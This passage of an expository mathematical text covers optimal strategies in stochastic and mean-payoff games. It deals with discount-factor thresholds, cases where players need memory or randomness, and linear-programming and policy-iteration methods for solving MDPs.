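For every β close to 1, each of Min's moves from x to y satisfies R(x, y) + βvᵦ(y) ≥ vᵦ(x), because the pair is optimal in the discounted game. If we insert the formula for vᵦ, the fastest-growing terms show that g(y) ≥ g(x). If g(y) = g(x), these terms cancel, and the next ones give

R(x, y) + h(y) − h(x) ≥ g(x).

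If g(y) is larger than g(x), this second inequality may fail, because Min's move may reduce the immediate payoff but lead to a worse long-run average for Min. We can restore the inequality by replacing h with u = h + Kg, where K is a constant large enough that the increase in Kg outweighs any such reduction. One K works for all moves because there are only finitely many.

At Max's states and at random states, the corresponding relations hold with equality on average. So after every history that ends at Xₖ,

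- the expected value of Rₖ + u(Xₖ₊₁) − u(Xₖ) is at least g(Xₖ),
- the expected value of g(Xₖ₊₁) is at least g(Xₖ).

We add up the first n steps and divide by n. The terms with u cancel in pairs, except for a remainder that tends to 0. The average of the random deviations from the expected values also tends to 0, by a version of the law of large numbers that allows each step to depend on the past. The numbers g(Xₖ) are bounded and never fall in expectation, so they converge with probability one by the same theorem that Zielonka uses for simple stochastic games.

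The lim inf of the average reward is therefore at least the limit of g(Xₖ), whose expected value is at least g(x₀). This holds for every strategy of Min, including those with memory and randomness. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Max's expected average reward against τ\* is at most g(x₀). So g(x₀) is the value of the mean-payoff game from x₀, and since σ\* and τ\* do not depend on x₀, they are uniformly optimal.

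### Reaching a target, and Condon's stopping games

Putting a reward of 1 on the target's loop turns a simple stochastic game into a mean-payoff game, so the theorem covers simple stochastic games too. Both players therefore have uniformly optimal pure stationary strategies, even if play can go on forever. In the example with x and y, the Blackwell-optimal strategy moves the token directly from x to the target.

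In 1992, Condon used a different method that avoids infinite play. At every move, the token goes to the losing sink with a tiny probability ε instead of moving as planned. The result is a stopping game, so its optimality equations have exactly one solution. In the example, they become x = (1 − ε) · max(1, y) and y = (1 − ε)x. The solution has x = 1 − ε, and only the direct move to the target attains the maximum.

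Stopping the game with probability ε at each move is equivalent to discounting it by β = 1 − ε. A play that needs T moves to reach the target survives long enough with probability βᵀ, which equals its discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − β. So stopping preserves optimal strategies whenever 1 − ε is above the Blackwell threshold.

To see how small this is, we can use a bound by Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Consider a game with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M. They prove that β is above the threshold if

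(1 − β)/β < 1/(4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of m, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a simple stochastic game with fair coins, W = 1 and M = 2. The last factor is at most 2ⁿ, so the right-hand side is at least 1/2²ⁿ⁺¹, and ε = 1/4ⁿ⁺¹ is small enough. For ten states, including the target and the losing sink, this is about one in four million.

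Fair coins can produce this probability if every arrow is given a row of 2n + 2 coin tosses. If they all come up heads, the token goes to the losing sink, and at the first tail it continues to its original destination. This adds only 2n + 2 states per arrow, even though ε is exponentially small.

Any pure stationary pair that is optimal from every state of the stopping game is also optimal in the original game. The two games' values differ slightly, but we can find the original values by calculating the probability that the same strategies reach the target without the extra tosses. Condon needed to preserve only whether Max's probability of winning exceeds 1/2, and her construction also uses a stopping probability that is exponentially small in the number of states.

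### How close to 1 is close enough?

Gurvich and Miltersen gave an explicit bound for mean-payoff games in 2008, and Andersson and Miltersen published it in 2009. Their proof writes the difference between the discounted payoffs of two pairs as a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in γ = 1 − β. After clearing denominators, its coefficients are integers of absolute value at most some R. If γ is smaller than 1/(2R), the lowest non-zero term outweighs all the others together, because its coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value. The difference therefore keeps the same sign for all such γ, and so the ranking of the two pairs does not change.

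Later authors improved the bound by controlling the polynomials more closely. Gaubert and colleagues found smaller coefficients and used a stronger theorem about the roots. Allamigeon and colleagues compare only strategies that differ at a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. For the seven-state game, the formulas give very different results:

| Source | Sufficient condition | Seven-state game |
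|---|---|---|
| Gurvich and Miltersen | 1 − β at most 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²)) | 1 − β about 10⁻⁸¹ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 1 − β below 2^(⌊2n/3⌋ − 2) / (nW · (2M)²ⁿ⁻¹ · C(2n − 1, ⌊2n/3⌋)) | 1 − β about 10⁻²⁴ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | (1 − β)/β below 1/(4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)) | 1 − β about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exact threshold | β above √(7/8) | 1 − β about 0.065 |

In the first row, M is the largest numerator or denominator in the game, which is 5 here. In the next two rows it is the common denominator of the probabilities, which is 20.

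Gaubert and two colleagues also derived bounds from the Mahler measure, another measure of a polynomial's size. These bounds relied on a theorem whose published statement omitted a necessary condition, and the 2026 paper, which all three co-wrote, corrects the bounds. The bound in the table does not depend on that theorem.

Even the oldest bound is good enough to convert an undiscounted game into a discounted one in polynomial time, because the number of digits in the required discount factor is polynomial in the size of the game. The number 10⁻⁸¹, for example, is tiny but takes only 81 decimal places to write down.

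The discounted game can still take very long to solve if the running time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β). With the 2026 bound for the seven-state game, value iteration could need about 40 billion rounds to reduce its error to a tenth. Gaubert and colleagues point out that combining their bounds with methods of this kind does not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

Better bounds cannot remove this problem entirely, because some games require a discount factor exponentially close to 1. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2013) prove in *On discounted approximations of undiscounted stochastic games and Markov decision processes* that this can happen with only one player and one random state, even if the rewards and probabilities are polynomially bounded. Allamigeon and colleagues restate the result as follows: in these examples, the distance from 1 shrinks roughly like 2^(−n/3), where the number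 of states is proportional to n.

Allamigeon and colleagues give a simpler example with more random states. In a version with eleven states, Max can stay at the starting state forever for a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and begin a series of up to ten coin tosses. The first tail returns the token to the start, but ten heads in a row take it to a trap where Max loses 1 at every step forever.

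If Max keeps accepting, the token eventually falls into the trap, so the mean payoff is −1 and staying put is better. But with β = 0.99, Max loses at most 100 in total in the trap, and each series of tosses leads there with probability only 1/1024. The expected loss per series is therefore less than 0.1, so Max should accept the reward of 1. Staying put becomes better only when β exceeds about 0.999. With thirty tosses instead of ten, 1 − β must be below about one in a billion for this to happen.

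In the general version of this example, the threshold contains the same factor Mⁿ⁻¹ as the upper bound. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open whether the remaining factor, C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋), is also necessary.

In games without random states, a discount factor within about 1/(8Wn³) of 1 is enough to find mean-payoff optimal strategies, according to a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that Gaubert and colleagues cite. For rewards of moderate size, this distance is only polynomially small, but the example by Boros and colleagues shows that a single random state can require an exponentially small distance. Blackwell optimality is more demanding even without random states. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one-player games of this kind in which the required distance shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

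## When do players need memory or randomness after all?

Pure stationary strategies suffice under the three payoffs considered so far. To find out whether they suffice under another payoff, we only need to look at games with one decision-maker, which are usually much easier to analyse. But small changes to the payoff or the rules produce games in which a player needs memory, randomness or both.

### From one player to two

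Suppose that, for a given payoff, Max has a uniformly optimal pure stationary strategy in every finite game where only Max has choices, and Min has one in every finite game where only Min does. Then both players have such strategies in every finite perfect-information stochastic game with that payoff. Gimbert and Zielonka (2016) prove this in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, and their theorem also covers players who rank outcomes without assigning them numbers.

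The proof uses induction on the number of spare moves. For example, a state where a player has three moves has two spare ones, and the seven-state game has two in total, one at a and one at b. If only one player has spare moves, the result follows from the assumption. Otherwise, we pick a state where Max has at least two moves, such as a, and make a copy of all the other states for each of these moves. When Max moves from a to r, the token enters the "r" copy and stays there until it next returns to a. Moving to b takes it to the "b" copy in the same way. The copies record Max's last move at a without affecting the play.

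Suppose Max always makes the same move at a. This leaves fewer spare moves, so by induction both players have uniformly optimal pure stationary strategies in the smaller game. If Max always chooses r, Min should move from b to t. If Max always chooses b, Min should move from b to s, which holds Max to 1/2 instead of 3/5. Min can combine these strategies by using the optimal one in each copy.

Once Min commits to the combined strategy, only Max has choices in the game with copies, so by assumption some pure stationary strategy is best for Max. This strategy makes the same move at every visit to a, so the token always returns to the same copy, where Min is already playing optimally. Max therefore gets no more than the value of the smaller game with that move. Starting from a, this is 4/5 for r and 1/2 for b. In the original game, Max can secure 4/5 by always choosing r. (If the game starts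 at another state, we start it in the copy that belongs to Max's best move.)

Min's combined strategy needs memory in the original game, because it depends on Max's last move at a. To find a pure stationary strategy for Min, we repeat the argument with one of Min's states in place of a. Any optimal strategy for Max and any optimal strategy for Min form an optimal pair, so the two arguments together give an optimal pair of pure stationary strategies.

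The assumption has to cover all one-player games, not only those obtained by fixing a strategy in the original game, because the game with copies has more states. For a version of the mean payoff, Cyrus Derman proved the one-player result in 1962, and Gimbert and Zielonka point out that the two-player result follows from it.

### Submixing and parity payoffs

*Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) shows that Max has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every finite perfect-information game whose payoff is shift-invariant and submixing. We can check both properties without analysing any games. A payoff is *shift-invariant* if adding or removing finitely many steps at the start of a play never changes it. To shuffle two plays, we cut both into finite pieces and take pieces from each in turn. A payoff is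 *submixing* if a shuffle never has a higher payoff than the better of the two plays. Min has an optimal pure stationary strategy if the payoff is shift-invariant and a shuffle never has a lower payoff than the worse of the two plays.

Suppose the token keeps returning to a state where Max has two moves, and we cut the play at each visit. The pieces that begin with one move form a play in which Max always makes that move there, and the remaining pieces form a play in which Max always makes the other. The actual play is a shuffle of these two, so Max cannot beat both by switching between the moves.

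The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since simple optimal strategies also exist for discounted payoffs, which are not shift-invariant, and for the mean payoff as defined here with the lim inf, which is not submixing. To see that the mean payoff is not submixing, take the reward sequence from the first section (one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on) and a second sequence with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Both have a mean payoff of 1/3. But if we take one reward from each in turn, every pair contains one 0 and one 1, so the average converges to 1/2.

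We can still use the condition if we replace the lim inf with the lim sup, roughly the highest level to which the average keeps returning. This payoff is submixing, so Max, playing alone, has an optimal pure stationary strategy for it. Under that strategy the average converges, so the lim inf and lim sup are equal. Since the lim inf never exceeds the lim sup, the strategy is also optimal for the lim inf. The step from one player to two then completes the proof.

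*Parity payoffs* satisfy both the submixing condition and its mirror image. Each state has a whole-number priority, and Max wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Computer scientists use parity payoffs to express requirements on systems that run forever. For example, if every state with an unanswered request has priority 1 and all others have priority 2, Max wins exactly when the system keeps returning to states with no unanswered request.

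*Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games* (Zielonka, 2004) proves by induction on the number of moves that both players have uniformly optimal pure stationary strategies under this payoff. The one-player case uses the fact that, with probability one, the states a play visits infinitely often form a set in which the player can keep the token forever and travel from any state to any other. If the highest priority in such a set is even, Max can win from anywhere in it by always taking a shortest path towards a state with that priority. Elsewhere, Max only has to maximise the probability of reaching such a set with an even highest priority.

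### Goals that combine several demands

Suppose Max owns a state m with moves to x and y, which both lead straight back to m. Max wins by visiting both x and y infinitely often. A pure stationary strategy always makes the same move at m, so it always loses. But Max can win by alternating, which takes one bit of memory, or by tossing a coin at every visit, which succeeds with probability one. This payoff is not submixing, because two losing plays, one that visits x but never y and one that visits y but never x, can be shuffled into a winning play. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, point out that the same choice between memory and randomness exists for any set of states in which the players can keep the token and move it from any state to any other.

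Randomness cannot always replace memory. In an example that Gimbert and Zielonka credit to Florian Horn, Max can either wait or try at every step. Each try produces a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and Max wins if the play contains at least one 1 and no 2. Max should try exactly once, which wins with probability 1/2. A stationary strategy wins with probability 0, because it either never tries, and so never produces a 1, or keeps trying and eventually produces a 2.

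A player who needs no memory in an MDP can need it against an opponent. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) studies games in which Max needs a positive mean payoff and the highest priority that occurs infinitely often must be even. In MDPs with this goal, Max has an optimal stationary strategy if it may use randomness. In each round of the paper's smallest two-player game, Min first visits priority 2, which gives Max a reward of −1, or priority 4, which gives Max −3. Max then moves from a state that is the same after either choice, and visits priority 1 for a reward of 2 or priority 3 for a reward of 4.

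With one bit of memory, Max can answer Min's 2 with 1 and Min's 4 with 3, and gain 1 in every round. Without memory, Max has to choose 3 with the same probability each time. If this probability is positive, Min can always choose 2, and the highest priority that keeps occurring is 3, which is odd. If it is zero, Min can always choose 4, and Max loses 1 per round. In a version with n even priorities, Max needs n memory states, and Dantam and Mayr prove that n states are always enough if Max may also randomise.

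The theorem of Gimbert and Zielonka does not extend to stationary strategies that use randomness. The proof relies on Max making one fixed move at the chosen state, so that the token always returns to the same copy. If Max randomises there, the token can switch between copies, and Max may need a different reply to Min's moves in each copy.

The memory a player needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. Dantam and Mayr consider players who collect several kinds of reward at once, where Max wins if every long-run average is positive. They construct games with 6k states in which Max needs 2ᵏ memory settings, so a game with 60 states can require 1,024. In MDPs with the same goal, stationary strategies with randomness suffice. By an argument of Gimbert and Kelmendi, remembering Min's latest move at each of Min's states is always enough for Max to achieve this goal in games.

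Other goals require unlimited memory. Suppose each step in Min's state lowers a running total by 1, and each step in Max's state raises it by 1. The owner of the current state decides whether to stay or move to the other state. Max wins if Min eventually stays in Min's state forever, or if that state occurs infinitely often and the total does not tend to minus infinity. Max can win by counting how far the total has fallen and staying long enough to bring it back to 0. But if Max has only finite memory, Min can stay so long on average that the total tends to minus infinity with probability one. Dantam and Mayr show that in MDPs with this goal, both players need no memory if they may randomise.

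The decision problem can be in NP and coNP even when a player needs memory. This is true of energy-parity games, which combine a parity condition with a limit on how far a running total may fall.

### Simultaneous moves

In matching pennies, Max and Min each choose heads or tails at the same time, and Max wins if the choices match. If Max commits to one side, Min can choose the other, so a pure strategy guarantees Max nothing. Tossing a fair coin guarantees Max a winning probability of 1/2, which is the value of the game.

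Simultaneous moves can also make the value irrational, even if all the numbers in the game are rational. Suppose Max wins if both players choose heads and loses if their choices differ. If both choose tails, a fair coin decides whether Max wins at once or the players start again. Let v be the value, so two tails are worth (1 + v)/2 to Max. If Max chooses heads with probability p, Min's two choices give Max p and (1 − p)(1 + v)/2. Max does best by making these equal, which gives v = (1 + v)/(3 + v). The solution between 0 and 1 is v = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

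Max still has an optimal stationary strategy in these two games, but has no optimal strategy in the *Big Match*, which Gillette introduced in his 1957 paper. Every day Min chooses 0 or 1, and Max tries to predict the choice. Max earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The game continues until Max first predicts 1, and that day's reward then repeats forever. The payoff is the long-run average of the daily rewards.

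Min can hold Max to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that Max can get as close to 1/2 as desired. Max picks a large number N and keeps track of k, the number of 0s Min has chosen so far minus the number of 1s. Each day, Max predicts 1 with probability 1/(k + N + 1)². This guarantees an average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.495 for N = 99.

No strategy for Max guarantees exactly 1/2. If Max never predicts 1, Min can choose 1 every day, and Max earns nothing. Otherwise, some sequence of Min's choices leads to a first day on which Max predicts 1 with positive probability p. If Min chooses 0 on that day, then with probability p Max is stuck with 0 forever. Min can toss a fair coin from then on, which holds Max to (1 − p)/2 overall. A stationary strategy does even worse. If it predicts 1 with positive probability every day, Min can always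 choose 0, and Max eventually gets stuck with 0.

### Hidden information

Suppose Min hides a coin in one hand, and Max then guesses which hand. The players move one at a time, but Max cannot see Min's choice, so the game is equivalent to matching pennies. Max again needs randomness to win with probability 1/2. If Max could see the coin, Max would not need randomness.

Hidden information can also make memory useful when there is no opponent. Suppose Max drives through two junctions that look alike, and has to turn left at the first and right at the second to reach the target. A strategy that depends only on what Max currently sees must treat both junctions the same way. If it always makes the same turn, it fails. If it turns left with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. But if Max can remember having passed a junction, Max can reach the target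 with certainty.

### Infinitely many states

Let Max own the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. At state n, Max can continue to state n + 1 or stop. Stopping leads to the target with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ and to the losing sink otherwise. Every state has value 1, because Max can make the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired by continuing long enough before stopping. But no strategy is optimal, because stopping at any state leaves some risk of losing, and never stopping means never reaching the target.

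Max needs memory if successful stops lead back to state 1 instead of the target, and Max wins by returning to state 1 infinitely often. A stationary strategy carries the same risk in every round, so Max eventually loses with probability one. With memory, Max can stop one state later in each round. If the first stop is at state 11, the total risk is at most 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/1024. Zielonka mentions that such games exist with only one player, and contrasts them with parity games without chance, where pure stationary strategies suffice even with infinitely many states.

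### Players whose interests are not opposed

If one player's gain is not the other's loss, the usual solution concept is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game with opposed interests, this is the same as a pair of optimal strategies. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, construct a game with two states in which no pair of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium from every starting state. Alice owns one state and Bob the other, and the owner can keep the token or send it across:

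| Move | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Alice sends | 0 | 3 |
| Bob keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Bob sends | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 3/4, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 4. If Bob always keeps the token, Alice should send it, because she then receives 3 at every later step, which is worth 9 to her. If Bob always sends it back, Alice gets nothing from sending, so she should keep it. Bob does better by doing the same as Alice. If she always sends, he gets 36/7 (about 5.1) by always sending and only 4 by keeping. If she always keeps, he should keep too. So for every pair of pure stationary strategies, one player would do better by switching.

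In the only stationary equilibrium, Alice sends with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 5/12. These probabilities make each player indifferent between keeping and sending. As an alternative, Zinkevich and colleagues propose *cyclic equilibria*, in which the players' strategies change in a repeating pattern.

Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved in the 1960s that every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium if the players may randomise. Hansen and Nie show that finding one in a two-player perfect-information game is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary table of payoffs, in the sense that both problems are complete for the complexity class PPAD. They also construct three-player games with rational rewards whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers. Without discounting, stationary equilibria may not exist even approximately. Flesch, Thuijsman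 and Vrieze (1997) give a three-player example in which every equilibrium is cyclic.

Memory is useful with several players because it makes threats possible. In a game by Ummels and Wojtczak, Alice moves first and can pass the token to Bob or to Carol. If Bob receives it, he can let Carol win or pass it to her. If Carol receives it, she must name Alice or Bob as the winner. Carol can win by threatening to name Bob if Alice passes her the token, and Alice if Bob passes it. Neither of them then gains by passing it to her, but Carol has to remember who passed it. With a stationary strategy, she would name at least one of them with positive probability, and that player would pass her the token.

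Ummels and Wojtczak use threats of this kind to prove that every finite game in which each player has a parity goal has an equilibrium in pure strategies with finite memory. If a player deviates, the others join forces against that player, which turns the rest of the game into a two-player game with opposed interests. But a game can have many equilibria, and they also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a particular player wins with probability one in at least one of them.

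The examples in this table show what can fail when we drop each assumption:

| Assumption | What can fail without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure stationary strategies suffice with one player | Max needs memory or randomness | Visiting both x and y forever |
| The one-player strategies are pure, not just stationary | Max needs memory against an opponent | Answering 2 with 1 and 4 with 3 |
| The players move one at a time | Pure strategies are not enough | Matching pennies |
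| | Max has no optimal strategy | The Big Match |
| The players see everything | Max needs randomness | Guessing which hand holds the coin |
| | Max needs memory | Two junctions that look alike |
| There are finitely many states | Max has no optimal strategy | Stopping later is always safer |
| | Max needs memory | Returning to state 1 forever |
| The players' interests are opposed | No pure stationary equilibrium exists | Alice and Bob keep or send the token |
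| There are only two players | A player needs memory to make threats | Carol names the winner |

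## How is the game solved once one player's strategy is fixed?

Once Max commits to a pure stationary strategy, Min's best response can be found in polynomial time by linear programming. The same is true with the roles reversed.

### From a game to an MDP

To set up Min's MDP, we delete every move from Max's states that Max's strategy does not use. The MDP has the same states as the game and at most as many arrows. In the seven-state game, if Max always moves from a to r, we delete the arrow from a to b, and Min's choice at b is the only decision left.

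A strategy with memory would give a larger MDP, because each state must also record what Max remembers. Suppose Max moves to b on the first two visits to a and to r from the third visit on. Min's best move at b may then depend on how many visits there have been, so we need up to three copies of the game. In general, a strategy with k memory settings can multiply the number of states by k. For the games from the previous section with 60 states and 1,024 memory settings, this could give an MDP with 61,440 states. Randomness alone does not make the MDP larger. If Max chooses r with probability 1/3 at every visit to a, then a becomes a random state.

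### The linear program for discounted payoffs

In a *linear program*, we choose values for unknowns to make a weighted sum of them as large or as small as possible, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Hansen and colleagues credit d'Epenoux and Derman with using linear programming for MDPs.

Suppose Min makes the decisions and the payoff is discounted. There is one unknown v(x) for each state x, and we maximise the sum of all the v(x) subject to

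- v(x) ≤ R(x, y) + βv(y) for every move of Min from x to y,
- v(x) = the sum of p(x, y) · (R(x, y) + βv(y)) over all arrows from x, if x is a random state.

Here Max's states count as random states. The program has n unknowns and at most one constraint per arrow, so it is about as long as the description of the MDP.

To prove that the solution is the list of values v\*, let T be Shapley's operator for this MDP. Any list v that satisfies the constraints also satisfies v ≤ Tv at every state. Raising the entries of a list never lowers the entries that T produces from it, so we can apply T to both sides again and again:

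v ≤ Tv ≤ T²v ≤ T³v ≤ …

These lists converge to v\*, so v is at most v\* at every state. Since v\* satisfies the constraints, it is the only list with the largest possible sum. The constraints only require v(x) to be at most the value of each of Min's options, and maximising the sum raises v(x) to the smallest of those values.

If Max makes the decisions instead, we reverse the inequalities and minimise the sum.

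### Reaching a target

For a simple stochastic game, we drop the rewards, replace β with 1 and set v(target) = 1. But if Min makes the decisions, the resulting program can give the wrong answer. In the example from the third section, Min owns x and y. Min can move from x to either y or a fair coin toss, and from y only to x. The constraints are x ≤ 1/2, x ≤ y and y ≤ x. Maximising the sum gives 1/2 for both states, although their true value is 0.

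We can avoid this error by first finding all the states of value zero and setting v to 0 there. To find them, we start with a set that contains only the target. We add a random state if at least one of its arrows leads into the set, and one of Min's states if all of its moves do. When we can't add any more states, Min can keep the token among the remaining ones forever, so they have value zero. Every state in the set has a positive value, because the token has some chance of reaching the target from it whatever Min does. In the example, the coin toss joins the set, but x and y do not.

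With these zeros in place, the linear program gives the correct values. Take any list v that satisfies the constraints, and let Min play an optimal pure stationary strategy. The constraints make v(x) at most the expected value of v at the token's position after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The token follows a finite Markov chain, so with probability one it eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, which is either the target, where v is 1, or a set of states from which it can't reach the target, where v is 0. The expected value of v at the token's position thus tends to the probability of reaching the target, so v(x) is at most the true value. The true values also satisfy the constraints, so they are the largest solution.

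When Max makes the decisions, we don't need the preliminary step. Requiring that no v(x) is negative is enough, because the minimisation then finds the smallest non-negative solution, which is the correct one. When several moves tie, Max can avoid going in circles by following a shortest path to the target from each state of positive value, using only moves of highest value.

In the seven-state game, only the losing sink has value zero. If Max always moves from a to r, then s has the value 1/4 + v_a/2 and t has the value 3/5, so we can write the program with two unknowns:

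maximise v_a + v_b subject to v_a = 4/5, v_b ≤ 1/4 + v_a/2 and v_b ≤ 3/5.

The first bound on v_b is 13/20 and the second is 12/20, so the solution is v_a = 4/5 and v_b = 3/5. Min's best response is to move from b to t.

If Max always moves from a to b, the equation v_a = 4/5 becomes v_a = v_b. The first bound is then v_b ≤ 1/4 + v_b/2, which means v_b ≤ 1/2. This is stricter than v_b ≤ 3/5, so both values are 1/2, and Min's best response is to move from b to s.

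### Mean payoff

For the mean payoff we need two unknowns per state, the long-run average g(x) and the correction h(x) from the third section. When Min makes the decisions, we maximise the sum of the g(x) subject to

- g(x) ≤ g(y) for every move of Min from x to y,
- g(x) + h(x) ≤ R(x, y) + h(y) for the same moves,

and at random states we replace the right-hand sides with averages and require equality.

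A small example shows why both kinds of constraint are necessary. At state x, Min can stay and pay 3 at every step, or pay 10 once and move to y, where the token stays forever and Min pays 1 per step. Min should move, so both states have value 1. Staying at x gives the constraint g(x) ≤ 3 and staying at y gives g(y) ≤ 1, since h cancels from both sides. Moving gives g(x) ≤ g(y) and g(x) + h(x) ≤ 10 + h(y). The solution has g(x) = g(y) = 1 and, for example, h(x) = 9 and h(y) = 0, where 9 is the extra cost of paying 10 rather than 1 on the first move. Without the constraint g(x) ≤ g(y), we could raise g(x) to 3 by making h(y) large. Without the constraints that contain h, the rewards would not appear.

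These are the inequalities from the third section's proof about opponents with memory. By the same argument, no solution has g above the true values. The numbers g and u = h + Kg from that proof satisfy all the constraints, and there g equals the true values, so maximising gives the true values. For Max's decisions, we again reverse the inequalities and minimise.

### Running time and exact answers

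Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, name Khachiyan's ellipsoid method (1979) and Karmarkar's interior point method (1984) as the first polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming. The ellipsoid method starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain a solution. If the centre violates a constraint, every solution lies on one side of a plane through the centre, and the method encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid. If the centre satisfies all the constraints, the method keeps the half where the objective is at least as good. The volume shrinks by a fixed factor each round, and a polynomial number of rounds gives a very close approximation to the optimum.

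We can turn this into an exact answer because the values are fractions of limited length. Some pure stationary strategy attains them, so they solve a system of linear equations. After clearing denominators, Cramer's rule gives each value as a quotient of two determinants with whole-number entries. If there are n equations and every entry is at most B in absolute value, each determinant is at most D = n! · Bⁿ in absolute value. D can be huge, but it has at most about n · log₂(nB) binary digits.

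Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so an approximation with an error below 1/(2D²) leaves only one candidate for the exact value. Continued fractions find this candidate quickly. With n = 10 and B = 20, for example, D is about 4 × 10¹⁹, so 40 correct decimal places are enough.

Value iteration can be extremely slow when the discount factor β is very close to 1. These algorithms avoid that problem because their running time depends on β only through the number of digits needed to write it down.

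### Why the same program fails with two players

If neither player's strategy is fixed, we can still write down all the inequalities. For the seven-state game they are

v_a ≥ 4/5, v_a ≥ v_b, v_b ≤ 1/4 + v_a/2 and v_b ≤ 3/5.

To get the correct values, we have to lower v_a until it equals the larger of its two lower bounds and raise v_b until it equals the smaller of its two upper bounds. Maximising v_a + v_b lets v_a grow without limit, and minimising the sum lets v_b fall without limit.

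Minimising v_a − v_b instead gives the correct values, 4/5 and 3/5, but the method fails in a slightly larger game. Suppose t leads to the target with probability 7/10, and Min owns three states like b, each with moves to s and t. Max can move from a to r or to any of the three. The correct values are 4/5 for a and 13/20 for each of Min's states, so the objective, v_a minus the sum of the other three values, is −1.15. But setting v_a to 9/10 lets us raise the other three to 7/10, which satisfies all the constraints and gives −1.2. The program returns the wrong values because raising v_a by 0.1 raises the upper bound on each of the other three values by 0.05.

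Counting v_a twice would fix this example, but the right weights vary from game to game, and the obvious way to calculate them requires knowing the optimal moves. We could also force v_a to equal one of its bounds by adding the equation (v_a − 4/5)(v_a − v_b) = 0, but this multiplies unknowns together, so the program would no longer be linear. In 2010, Hansen and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a short linear program for the two-player game, and cited Condon on the failure of natural attempts.

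### Policy iteration

People often solve MDPs by *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960. It starts with any pure stationary strategy and computes its payoffs by solving a system of linear equations. It then switches to the best move at every state where another move would be better given these payoffs, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Strategy iteration extends the method to two players.

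Suppose Max always moves from a to b in the seven-state game, and Min starts by moving from b to t. The payoffs at a and b are both 3/5, so s is worth 1/4 + 3/10 = 11/20. This is better for Min than 3/5, so Min switches to s. The payoffs at a and b fall to 1/2. The method then stops, because t is still worth 3/5 and switching back would be worse for Min.

Another approach is the *simplex method*, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints define. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, apply it to a second linear program for the discounted MDP. Its unknowns, called *fluxes*, measure how often the player uses each move. If we place one unit of sand on every state, move it according to a strategy, and remove a fraction 1 − β of it at each step, the flux of a move is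 the total amount of sand that passes through it. Multiplying each move's reward by its flux and adding the results gives the sum of the strategy's payoffs from all starting states.

The corners of this region correspond exactly to the pure stationary strategies, and each step of the simplex method changes the move at one state. Under *Dantzig's rule*, the new move is the one with the largest gain, meaning the improvement from using that move once and then following the current strategy.

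### Counting operations regardless of the number of digits

To show that the threshold problem lies in NP and coNP, we only need an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the input length, so Khachiyan's 1979 result on the ellipsoid method is enough. But the method's running time depends on the length of the numbers in an unusual way, because longer numbers both slow each operation and increase the number of operations, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

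In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons depends only on how many numbers the input contains. Dadush and colleagues also require that the numbers not grow too long during the calculation, since repeated multiplication can double their length at every step. For an MDP, the same limit on the number of operations would have to hold whether the rewards have two digits or two million.

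Yinyu Ye published the first strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002). It is an interior point method that takes at most a constant times n⁴(log(1/(1 − β)) + log n) operations. He proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that two much older methods, policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule, are also strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor.

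Post and Ye summarise the argument for Dantzig's rule. Suppose the player maximises the payoff, and let Δ be the largest gain of any move. The total flux of any strategy is n/(1 − β), so the sum of the payoffs is at most Δn/(1 − β) below its optimum. Switching to the move with gain Δ gives that move at least one unit of flux, which raises the sum by at least Δ. Each switch therefore reduces the remaining gap by at least a fraction (1 − β)/n. With ten states and β = 0.9, that fraction is 1%.

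At any stage, some move in the current strategy accounts for at least 1/n of the gap. Its flux is at most n/(1 − β) now and at least 1 in any strategy that uses it. Once the gap has shrunk by more than a factor of n²/(1 − β), the move can therefore never return. In the example this factor is 1,000, and 688 switches are enough to exceed it. If there are m moves in total, the method eliminates them one after another and finishes within a constant times

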